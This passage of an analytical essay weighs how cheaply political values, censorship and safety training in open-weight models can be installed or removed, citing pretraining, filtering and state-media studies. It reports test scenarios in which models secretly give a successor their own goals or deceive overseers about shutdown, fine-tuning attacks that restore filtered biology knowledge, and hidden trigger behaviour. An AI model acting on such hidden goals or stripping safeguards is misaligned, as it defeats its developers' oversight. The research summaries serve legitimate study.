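In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the first approach by pretraining several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to instil good behaviour by AI systems, such as accepting a shutdown instead of deceiving the people in charge. The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, better text in a final stage of base-model training called midtraining. For one model, the researchers added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems resist temptation.

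Each test scenario gave the models two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. Before post-training, the model trained without the extra documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time.

The researchers then gave both models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. Post-training therefore did not erase the effect of the extra documents. The documents also lowered the model's average score on seven tests of general ability by about four percentage points.

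The researchers had written about 2,800 documents for each of the scenarios behind these figures. The effect also extended to scenarios without any documents, where the rates were 31% and 7%. Less closely related material, such as classic novels rewritten to include a friendly AI companion, had far less effect than documents about the kinds of dilemma in the test. A developer who wanted official answers about Taiwan would probably need documents about Taiwan, since patriotic stories might not be enough.

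Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only at the end, by training a finished base model on another one billion tokens, half of them from the good-behaviour documents. After post-training, this model also chose the bad action about 9% of the time. A developer may therefore be able to add a value to an existing base model for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. The result also suggests that the kind and amount of text matter more than how early the model sees it.

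A third model trained throughout on documents in which AI systems behave badly. After post-training, it chose the bad action 21% of the time, less often than the model with no extra documents. When the researchers added the bad documents only near the end, the rate was about 43%. They suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. If the same is true of politics, a government that filled a model's pretraining with official text could make the official line easier to train away. The researchers did only one pretraining run for each mixture, so this odd result may be due to chance.

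### An effect that mostly disappeared

A value taught through documents proved fragile in a much smaller experiment. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on roughly 2,500 AI-written documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. An AI judge then graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

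| Further training on unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first 2,500 unrelated examples removed about five-sixths of the documents' advantage, and after 5,000 the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. None of the examples argued against compassion for animals.

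The table exaggerates the initial advantage of documents over questions and answers, because the documents supplied 27 times as many relevant tokens. The scores seem to depend on how a model answers as well as on its values, since ordinary examples raised the second model's score by 11 points. In a separate comparison, training on animal documents made a model more compassionate towards people, and that effect did last through further training.

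Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because of the order of training. Tice and colleagues added documents to a base model, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh added them to a model that was already a chat assistant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained only a small adapter, on about a thousandth as many tokens. The relative amount of later training doesn't seem to explain the difference. Tice and colleagues' late documents came to 500 million tokens, and their effect lasted through about four billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal documents probably contained more tokens than the examples that overrode their effect.

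### Surviving ordinary training and surviving removal

Both studies mainly tested whether a value survives training that has some other purpose. This matters to a developer whose customers adapt a model for their own business, but deliberate removal is a much harder test. Someone removing a value writes examples that contradict it on the same subjects, and trains the model on them until the value disappears.

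The post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* did not do this. Its safety examples mostly taught the models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, which has little to do with accepting shutdown. Tice and colleagues later trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the models' behaviour hardly changed. This counts somewhat against elasticity, which would have moved the model trained without extra documents back towards its original 45%.

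The researchers' closest test to an attack was training adapters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. This narrow training made every model they tested behave badly more generally, and no pretraining mixture consistently protected against it. After the financial training, the model trained on billions of tokens about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

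A small adapter trained on a different subject therefore undermined a value that the developers had built into the model during pretraining. Training on examples that directly contradicted the value would probably work at least as well, although the researchers did not test this.

### Leaving material out

Filtering has resisted deliberate attacks much better, at least for technical knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. A program flagged any document that contained at least two technical terms from a list. The strictest version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing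 used for training.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on one version of a test of hazardous biology, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The protection held throughout, whereas TAR reliably withstood only about 500 steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't weaken the protection either, though it quickly undid an alternative defence that the researchers had added after pretraining.

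Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost $170 at the $5 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is little computing, and that someone who can run 100 training steps can usually run thousands. They think attackers would have more trouble getting suitable text than computing power. The documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

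The protection also fails when a user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding a second defence after pretraining prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every model.

The researchers also tried replacing true information with false information. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents with incorrect science, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that the models learned the subject's vocabulary from the false documents, and that the documents contradicted one another too much to create a coherent false belief. A government that wants to replace an event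 with an official version would need its documents to agree, and state media are good at keeping their accounts consistent.

Filtering may work less well when the unwanted knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering can limit abilities such as offensive hacking, which is closely tied to defensive cybersecurity. The knowledge a model needs to protect software probably also lets it find many of the software's weaknesses.

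O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text or comply with harmful requests. When other researchers filtered toxic material from pretraining data, their models did not consistently resist later fine-tuning any better. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model that never saw them can't easily produce it. A propensity requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text.

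Political values include both knowledge, such as how many people died on a particular night, and propensities, such as a habit of giving one government the benefit of the doubt. Filtering pretraining data might keep a model from learning the death toll, but it probably wouldn't control the habit.

### State media in the pretraining text

Governments already influence pretraining without help from AI developers, because they publish large amounts of free text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 190 million documents from the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for an official app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from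 Chinese Wikipedia.

The proportion was much higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, of which between 3% and 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

State media can make up even more of the text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that these articles account for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Developers in any country who train a model to speak Uyghur are therefore likely to train it partly on government news.

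Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an American model trained on very little Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Other state news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer to whether China is an autocracy changed from yes to no.

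The researchers gave every version the same instruction training in English before testing it, so the slant survived training in another language. As with the animal documents, though, this does not show that it would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of state media in a normal corpus. The model saw the articles after the rest of its pretraining, and text seen last tends to have more influence than the same text scattered among trillions of tokens.

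Commercial models show signs of the same effect. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on politics in 38 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. The less open a country's media, the more often an answer in its language was more favourable to those in power than the answer in English. This is only a correlation, and countries with closed media differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with the much smaller shift towards China that Bladon and Bent found in base models when prompted in Chinese rather than English.

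Some developers filter this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers remove Russian state propaganda from the pretraining text. They argue that Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects, so Russian web pages on those subjects don't reflect what people in Russia would freely write. This is a reasonable case for filtering, but filtering is still a political choice, and another user could probably reverse its effect. If 6,400 articles were enough to shift Llama towards China's government, a few thousand from Russian state media might shift TildeOpen towards Russia's.

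### Erasing an event

Suppose a developer wanted a model that had never learned that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. *Deep Ignorance* shows that the developer could afford to filter the pretraining data, but catching every mention of the killings would be much harder. A pretraining set of 25 trillion tokens contains about 25 billion documents if each has 1,000 tokens. If one document in 100,000 mentions the killings, there are 250,000 to find. They would be in dozens of languages and refer to the killings by many names, including euphemisms that Chinese internet users invented to avoid censorship. A filter that caught 99% of these documents would miss 2,500, which could easily be enough for the model to learn the main facts.

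Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again. They also cite research in which models inferred knowledge from scattered facts in their training data. Even if a developer filtered out direct accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, a model might infer that it happened from the European Union ending weapons sales to China that year, Zhao Ziyang losing his post the same year and people in Hong Kong holding vigils every June.

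The developer could remove those documents as well, but the model would then be unable to explain the arms embargo, Zhao's fall or much of Hong Kong's recent politics. A simple keyword filter would also delete biographies of Deng Xiaoping and guidebooks that mention the square. When O'Brien and colleagues removed 8% of their documents to block one area of biology, the model's knowledge of other subjects hardly suffered. Historical topics are harder to separate because understanding one event depends on knowing about others.

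All this work would be easy to undo. The filtering of hazardous biology withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning because that material is a large body of difficult knowledge, whereas a short encyclopedia article covers the main facts about 1989. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole scientific fields seems to give lasting protection, but filtering narrower scientific topics does not. A single historical event is narrower still, and a few documents, in training or in the prompt, could restore the model's knowledge of it.

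### Slanting the whole corpus

A general slant would probably be harder to reverse completely than the omission of a single event. If a model's pretraining text described every dispute from one government's side, left out that government's failures and quoted its critics only to rebut them, the slant would affect thousands of subjects. Anyone trying to remove it would never think to check many of those subjects, and would have no short list of facts to restore.

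The average tilt might still be easy to shift. Chen et al. and Graham et al. shifted models' politics with 50 to 1,000 examples, and the effects spread to other subjects. But pretraining had already exposed those models to arguments from both sides, so fine-tuning only had to change which ones they used. A model pretrained on one side's text might learn a more critical tone from a few hundred examples but still lack the facts to support it, and could even invent them.

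Supplying the missing facts would take more text, but a feasible amount. Ten 1,000-token documents on each of 5,000 subjects would total 50 million tokens, about the size of Arete's training run. Most of the expense would come from choosing the subjects and finding reliable documents. To avoid choosing subjects, a remover could continue pretraining on several billion tokens from an open collection of web text, which already covers most subjects from many points of view.

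The government would also have trouble slanting all of the pretraining data. Its own media don't publish enough to fill a modern pretraining set, and a model trained only on approved text would probably be worse at science and programming. A realistic slanted corpus would therefore contain a lot of foreign text, along with some of the facts the government wanted to exclude.

### What each side would pay

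For a model with 27 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens of pretraining, the formula used earlier gives

$$6 \times (27 \times 10^{9}) \times (25 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.1 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, this takes about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $14 million at $5 each. That speed is realistic for a well-run project, since Tice and colleagues reached about $4.5 \times 10^{14}$. The other costs follow from the same assumptions:

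| Who pays | Task | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pretraining once | $14 million |
| Developer | Filtering, at 0.83% of the computing | $120,000 |
| Developer | Training on extra documents equal to 1% of the text | $140,000 |
| Developer | Writing those documents, at $5 per million tokens | $1.25 million |
| Remover | Fine-tuning on as much text as Arete | $30 to $325 |
| Remover | Continued pretraining on 10 billion tokens | $5,700 to $62,000 |

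The developer has to pretrain the model anyway, so it would be unfair to count the whole $14 million as the cost of installing the political value. If the first attempt works, the only added cost is for the filtering or the extra documents. That cost could be much lower than the table suggests if, as Tice and colleagues found, a small amount of text near the end of training works nearly as well.

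The developer has to pay the full cost again whenever it needs to change something deep in the model. A filter may have missed too much, or the official line may have changed. China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, lost the post in 2023 after seven months, and a model built on approved text from that spring would have described him as a minister in good standing. The developer could correct this with a quick fine-tune, but if a quick fine-tune can override the model's pretraining, someone trying to remove the developer's values can use one too. If a value were too deep for others to change, the developer would need another expensive training run to update it.

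The remover's costs in the table are much less certain than the developer's, because nobody knows how much training it would take to remove a pretrained slant. In the biology experiment, the failed attacks used about 34 GPU-hours each, while Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU-hours to train a model of the same size. An attack ten times as long would still use less than 2% of that compute, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether it would succeed.

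### The missing experiment

None of these studies pretrained a model on politically slanted text and then measured the cost of removing the slant. Waight and colleagues added a slant but did not try to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues ran serious attacks, but these tried to restore biology knowledge left out of pretraining. Tice and colleagues added a value but did not then train their models on examples that directly opposed it.

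A reasonable version of the experiment would need three pretraining runs. The first model would train on an ordinary corpus. The second would train on the same corpus with one government's state media added and most criticism of that government removed. The third would train on the ordinary corpus without the documents about a single event. The researchers would then fine-tune a copy of the first model to have the same slant as the second, so that the two started with equal scores but had acquired the slant at different stages of training.

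An outside team would attack all the models with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and record the computing and staff time for each number of examples. The team would test general ability and each form of political value, on subjects not covered by the examples and in at least two languages.

If the second model needed many times more examples than the fine-tuned copy to reach the same low level of slant, building the value into pretraining would have made it more durable. If both needed about the same number, the developer would have gained nothing by starting earlier. The third model would show how few documents it takes to restore the model's knowledge of one event. Repeating the test with a Western government's media would help separate the effect of the slant from that of the language.

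Tice and colleagues report a cost of $35,000 per run for models with 6.9 billion parameters, so the three runs would cost about $105,000, plus the work of preparing the text. A first step would cost far less, because Tice and colleagues have published their models. Someone could take the model trained on text about well-behaved AI and the one trained without that text, fine-tune both on examples of the opposite behaviour, and count how many examples each needed before its behaviour changed.

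## What this means for states that release or adopt open-weight models

China and the United States both want people in other countries to use their open-weight models, and both have views about what values those models should have. Neither government can protect those values once the weights are public. How much this matters depends on what each government wants to achieve, and China's legal demands are narrower than they first appear.

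### What China requires

The main content rules come from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with obscenity and false information. They also require providers to make their training data more truthful, objective and diverse. Doing that thoroughly for the events of 1989 would conflict with the ban on harming the nation's image.

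These duties apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and others that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there. Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if people reach its model only through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model. The duties therefore fall on whoever runs the service, and they don't cover weights that someone in Brazil downloads and runs for customers there.

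These rules would not seem to require a Chinese developer to train official views into a model if it published the weights only for foreigners and offered no service at home. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also serve the Chinese public, and it is simpler to train one model that is acceptable at home than to maintain two. That could explain why people abroad get official answers, although it doesn't rule out a deliberate plan to persuade them.

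The rules fit open weights poorly. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model with further training and report the matter. Alibaba can do that for the model on its own servers, but not for copies on other people's computers. A technical standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, likewise sets out how service providers should assess their training data, models and safety measures.

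China's leaders have endorsed both openness and control. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) urged countries to encourage open source and sharing, and also to keep AI "secure and controllable". He also said AI should not erode the uniqueness of each country's culture. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims. Xi's phrase about open source dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, so it is weak evidence of a firm commitment to open weights.

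Earlier in July, officials had met large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed (Fortune, 2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the draft sets three thresholds for large models: more than $10^{26}$ training operations, more than two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Open-source releases would get a licence automatically, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered.

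The reported criteria cover computing power, sensitive data and sensitive uses, but not a model's answers about politics. For instance, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data.

The size thresholds would also miss the models that are cheapest to retrain. Pretraining a model like Qwen3.8-27B takes about $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the earlier estimate, which is 1/24 of the compute threshold. Its parameter count is 1/74 of the two-trillion-parameter threshold.

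### What the United States wants

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for "leading open models founded on American values". It argues that start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data need models they can run themselves. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) infers that the plan is also meant to get other countries to choose American models over Chinese ones.

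The plan tells the government to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI has run such tests, including the one in which Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with far more talking points in Chinese than in English.

The US government has set a rule about the values of the language models it buys. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the plan would let federal contractors use only models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". An executive order issued the same day put this into effect. The rule applies to companies that sell to the government, but not to someone abroad who downloads an American model and retrains it.

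By 2026 US officials were also considering ways to keep Chinese models out of the country. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department weighed adding their developers to the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, lists other proposals, including emergency powers over commercial transactions, a ban on government use and disclosure requirements. It notes that American companies already use Chinese open models widely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, so a broad ban would be expensive for the companies that rely on them.

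A state that bans models by origin would also have to decide whether the ban covers Arete. Its weights are mostly Alibaba's work, but an American company changed its political answers by training it to drop the Chinese government's account. If the concern is propaganda, testing the specific copy makes more sense than asking where its base model came from, though origin still matters if the concern is a hidden weakness or dependence on a rival's industry.

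### How cheap removal could defeat the purpose

Suppose a government wants people abroad to hear its account of Taiwan from an AI model. It supports a developer that spends about $14 million on pretraining and a little more on political training, then releases the weights for free. A foreign company spends a few hundred dollars on computing and, as Nous Research did with Qwen3.8-27B, removes nearly all the propaganda that its own test can detect while keeping almost all of the model's ability.

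The organizations most able to remove a message from a model often have the largest audiences. A search company, a cloud provider or a foreign government can afford to retrain a model and may have a political or commercial reason to do so. Millions of people might then use the retrained model without modifying anything themselves.

This is a good argument against using open weights to persuade foreigners, but it doesn't count against other aims a government might have. Being able to remove a model's political values cheaply hardly threatens China's control at home, because a company that offered Arete to the Chinese public would have to follow the same content rules as Alibaba. Webster doubts that officials are very worried about dissidents using open models, since people in China must verify their identity to get online and reach large audiences, and the most capable models can need hardware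 worth millions of dollars.

If the Chinese government mainly wants foreign companies to depend on Chinese technology, it may benefit when censorship is cheap to remove. Some companies hesitate to build on Chinese models because of inherited censorship, and a corrected version gives them one less reason to hesitate. A company that adopted a corrected version of Qwen would still be using Alibaba's architecture and waiting for its next release. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls open models a rare chance to build worldwide dependence on Chinese technology. Webster adds that people who use Qwen may send more business to Chinese cloud companies, and that a well-received release helps a start-up attract investors and staff.

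The same distinction applies to American models. A foreign government could retrain Llama to give that government's account of a war. The United States would then lose any influence it had hoped to gain from the model's values, but keep the commercial benefit of having another country build on Llama.

### How far defaults reach

The persuading government's best counterargument is that most people never change a model's politics. A small business that uses Qwen to summarise invoices has no reason to pay even $30 to correct its answers about Xinjiang. Narrative steering makes users even less likely to act, because a fluent answer that omits a fact shows no obvious sign of a problem. A value can therefore stay in place for years even if it is cheap to remove.

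Inside China, the reply is clearly right. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues) cites figures of more than 600 million users and 188 government-approved providers in 2024. People who use an approved service get the provider's version of the model, and they can't retrain it because it runs on the provider's servers.

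Censorship has hindered Chinese models abroad less than many observers predicted when Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie in 2023. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and others have since shown that they can compete on the world market. Price is an obvious reason. Ablove and colleagues report that a million tokens of output cost $2.19 from DeepSeek's R1 and $60 from OpenAI's o1, a comparable model at the time. A company that saves 96% may well tolerate bad answers about Tiananmen, which its customers are unlikely to ask about.

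Adoption alone doesn't show that people use the original version, though. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. But Hugging Face's count can include compressed copies and models adapted to a language or a business task, and few of these are likely to be attempts to change a model's politics. As the Japanese models based on Qwen showed, retraining for another purpose can leave official positions in place.

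Download figures don't show how many people use each version of a model, because one download can serve one person or ten million. For example, 100 organisations might download the same model. If 99 leave it unchanged and serve 1,000 people each, while the other retrains it and serves ten million, the original accounts for 99% of the copies but about 1% of the users. The better measure is the share of users each version serves, or of political questions it answers, but hosting companies rarely publish that.

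Hardware makes this a practical problem for large models. R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB at 8 bits each, which is more than eight 80 GB graphics processors can hold. Most people who want R1 will therefore use someone else's copy, and whoever runs that copy chooses the default. Perplexity changed the default for its own customers. Qwen3.8-27B needs only about 27 GB at the same precision, so an individual with a high-end graphics card can run it. Its developer's default therefore probably reaches more of its users directly.

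The newsletter Interconnects, commenting on the 2025 plan, observed that start-ups mostly built on Qwen, while larger companies were more hesitant to adopt Chinese models. Start-ups have less money for political testing, so they seem more likely to leave a model's original values unchanged. The companies with the most customers may avoid these models or modify them.

Even an unmodified model has few chances to persuade anyone if people mostly use it for work. Suppose that 100 million people abroad use Chinese open-weight models and each asks 1,000 questions a year. One question in 1,000 touches on a subject with an official line, 80% of the questions go to an unmodified model, and that model gives propaganda 22% of the time, as Qwen3.8-27B did on Nous's test. The result is

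$$10^8 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.8 \times 0.22 = 17.6 \text{ million}$$

answers containing propaganda a year, or about one answer in 5,700. Everything except the 22% is invented, and even that figure comes from questions chosen to provoke official answers. The calculation mainly shows what removal would have to achieve. If hosts retrained enough copies to cut the unmodified share from 80% to 20%, the total would fall to 4.4 million. That is a large fall, but the remaining audience would still cost the government almost nothing to reach.

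Defaults are therefore a partial answer to the objection, because they let a government influence people who don't notice or don't care, which may be all it wants. They work poorly on a wary foreign government, a large company or a newspaper, since these users have the most reason to check a model and the money to change it.

### Filters that stay on the company's servers

In March 2025 Ablove and colleagues studied the filters that five Chinese services ran outside their models. With help from three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each version five times. They recorded the data passing between their browser and each service's servers, and could often tell whether the service had blocked a question before the model answered, after a web search or while the answer was appearing.

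This table gives the number of questions, out of 80 in each language, that each service blocked at least once:

| Service | Company | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | Moonshot | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 3 | 5 | 6 |

When asked who leads China, Qwen named Xi Jinping, but the service's filter then replaced the answer on the screen with a warning about inappropriate content. The censorship came entirely from the filter. A model can also censor its own answers without a filter intervening. Doubao's low numbers therefore don't show that it answers freely, because the study excluded refusals and slanted answers from the models themselves.

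The services blocked questions very consistently, but not answers. In 349 cases, a service blocked an answer to a question at least once, but it did so all five times in only 29 of them. An answer's wording varies between attempts, and a filter may react to one version and not another. The study also describes the services at a single point in time, and all of them have changed since.

The researchers think companies use filters because training alone is too unreliable to meet strict legal rules. Filters are also much easier to update. When a minister falls from favour, a company can add the name to a list the same day.

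However, a company's filter works only on the service it runs. The downloaded file contains Qwen's weights but not the filtering program on Alibaba's servers, and Ablove and colleagues note that the open-source versions lack these mechanisms. An American cloud company that hosts Qwen can run it without a filter or add its own. The Chinese companies' own services appear to apply the same filters abroad, since the researchers found no sign of different blocking when they used the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

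Censorship that a company applies only on its website does not carry over to downloaded copies of the model. A government that cares about foreign users therefore has a reason to want its values in the weights. Tests on the website can also badly overstate how much censorship the downloaded model contains.

### A releasing state's options

A government that wants more than the default can try several methods. The costs below exclude the cost of making the model and come from the earlier estimates where those exist.

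| Option | Extra cost | Whom it reaches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on defaults | Almost nothing | Users of unmodified copies | A popular host retrains the model |
| Slant the pretraining text | Up to about $1.4 million for a 27-billion-parameter model | The same users, and perhaps some who retrain for other purposes | Someone trains on opposing material |
| Tamper-resistant training | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some of the model's ability | Customers who retrain lightly | Someone trains longer or differently |
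| Hidden conditional behaviour | Little to install, but a great deal of trust if it comes to light | People who meet the trigger without knowing it | Someone finds the trigger |
| Control hosting | Chips, electricity and staff | Users of the official service | Users run the public weights elsewhere |
| Licence terms | Lawyers | Companies with a reputation to protect | Anonymous users ignore them |
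| Keep the weights closed | Foreign adoption and goodwill | Everyone who uses the model | Users choose an open rival |

Slanting the pretraining text remains untested as a way to make political values last. Tamper resistance seems a poor choice for a government releasing a model, because TAR makes the model less capable for every user, including those who would never have tried to change its political answers. The government would make its model less attractive to slow down the people least likely to accept its message.

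Hidden behaviour suits sabotage better than persuasion, and it carries a severe risk for the releasing state. Investigators can keep examining published weights for years, so better methods may later expose a trigger that nobody found at release. Discovery would probably damage trust in every model from that country. Differences in the code that some Chinese models write for different customers have already caused alarm, although nobody has shown that a developer intended them.

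Licence restrictions work on some people. Terms that restrict distillation helped push Nous towards an open teacher model for Arete. A developer could also forbid users to change a model's political answers. Most Western companies with a legal department would then avoid the model or ask for different terms.

An anonymous hobbyist would ignore a licence clause that banned changing the model's political values. To enforce it, the developer would have to identify the hobbyist and persuade a foreign court to uphold a ban on correcting propaganda, which seems unlikely to succeed. Every potential customer could also learn from the clause that the model contains political values its maker wants to protect. DeepSeek instead released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model.

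Control over hosting is much stronger while it lasts, because the company can change its filter at any time, watch for new kinds of question and apply the same rules in every country. China's draft export controls happen to favour this arrangement for restricted models. In a statement published in Yicai's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026), the commerce ministry says the controls cover installing a restricted model on systems abroad but not access through APIs, apps and websites. A Chinese company that uses its own cloud abroad could qualify for an automatic licence.

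Hosting needs a lot of computing power, which Chinese companies lack. Webster points out that their limited access to chips makes it hard to serve users and train new models at once, which is one reason to let others run the weights. Organisations that can't send sensitive data to an outside company also can't use a hosted service. Above all, hosting gives little control over foreign users if the same weights can be downloaded, since a customer who dislikes the official service can use a different host.

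Only closed weights solve that problem, but they give up most of what made open release attractive. Businesses abroad would have to choose between a closed Chinese service with political filters and a closed American one, and many would choose the American one or whatever open model remained. Closing future models also wouldn't recall models already released. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft export rules exclude technology that is already public. Even if the rules did cover it, a government couldn't retrieve it.

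Developers may close some models for commercial reasons before they do so for political ones. Schaefer observes in DigiChina's *Forum* that training costs keep rising and developers will need more revenue to cover them. A developer could keep its best model on its own servers and publish smaller ones. It would then have tight control over paying users but very little over everyone else.

For a government in China's position, the cheapest sensible policy is probably to use filters at home, accept whatever influence the models' default answers have abroad, and spend nothing on making those defaults hard to remove. It would lose the most suspicious users, but a chatbot was unlikely to persuade them anyway. A government that could not tolerate uncensored copies would have to keep its models closed and accept a smaller audience.

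### A state that adopts a foreign model

A government that adopts an open-weight model can change its political values more easily than the state that released it can protect them. The government can download a model whose pretraining cost millions of dollars, retrain it for hundreds or thousands of dollars, and run it on its own computers. Chatham House argues that this control makes Chinese open models attractive to countries that worry about their sovereignty and would otherwise have to sign a contract with an American provider. An American open-weight model offers the same kind of control if it is good enough for the job.

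Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, develops a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the earliest versions from scratch, then built later ones on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and, in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. Starting from an existing model lets a small country spend its money on languages and subjects that foreign developers neglect. Switching between base models also keeps the country from depending on one supplier.

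Training a model to write better Tamil or Indonesian doesn't guarantee that its politics will change, however. Regional text contains few examples that contradict a Chinese official account of Tiananmen, or an American assumption about some other subject, so both could survive the training. A government that wants the model to give its own account of a subject has to include that subject in the training data and then check the result.

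Checking a model takes more work than the training run. Suppose Singapore tested a full-size and a compressed copy of a model on 5,000 questions, asking each question five times in each of the country's four official languages. That would produce 200,000 answers. At 500 tokens each and the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, generating them would cost $500. Reviewing 2% of them at three minutes each would take one person 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Writing 5,000 good questions and agreeing on the answers would take much longer.

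This test would still miss rare triggers and weaknesses in the code a model writes, which need other tests. A ministry can reasonably accept that gap in a model that drafts letters, but probably not in one that writes software for a power grid. Western base models need the same test, because an adopter that replaces Qwen with Llama for political reasons is exchanging one set of leanings for another. It may prefer Llama's leanings, but it shouldn't assume they are neutral.

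The government has to repeat much of this for every new base model. It can reuse its questions and training data, but the same training may not work again. The small set of preference pairs that corrected Qwen3.6 barely changed Qwen3.8. The government also can't count on getting the next model. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column on the export proposals, argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it could. Washington has similar power over American companies. A copy already on the government's own servers will keep working, though it will fall behind newer models.

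Some governments may decide that dependence is the larger problem. Taiwan is developing a model with government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to avoid relying on Chinese data and models, according to Johanna Costigan in DigiChina's *Forum*. Training on local data helps a model reflect local values, whether the base model is domestic or foreign. Pretraining a base model at home also protects against behaviour a supplier has hidden in its model and against a future export ban, but it costs far more than adapting a foreign one and usually produces a weaker model.

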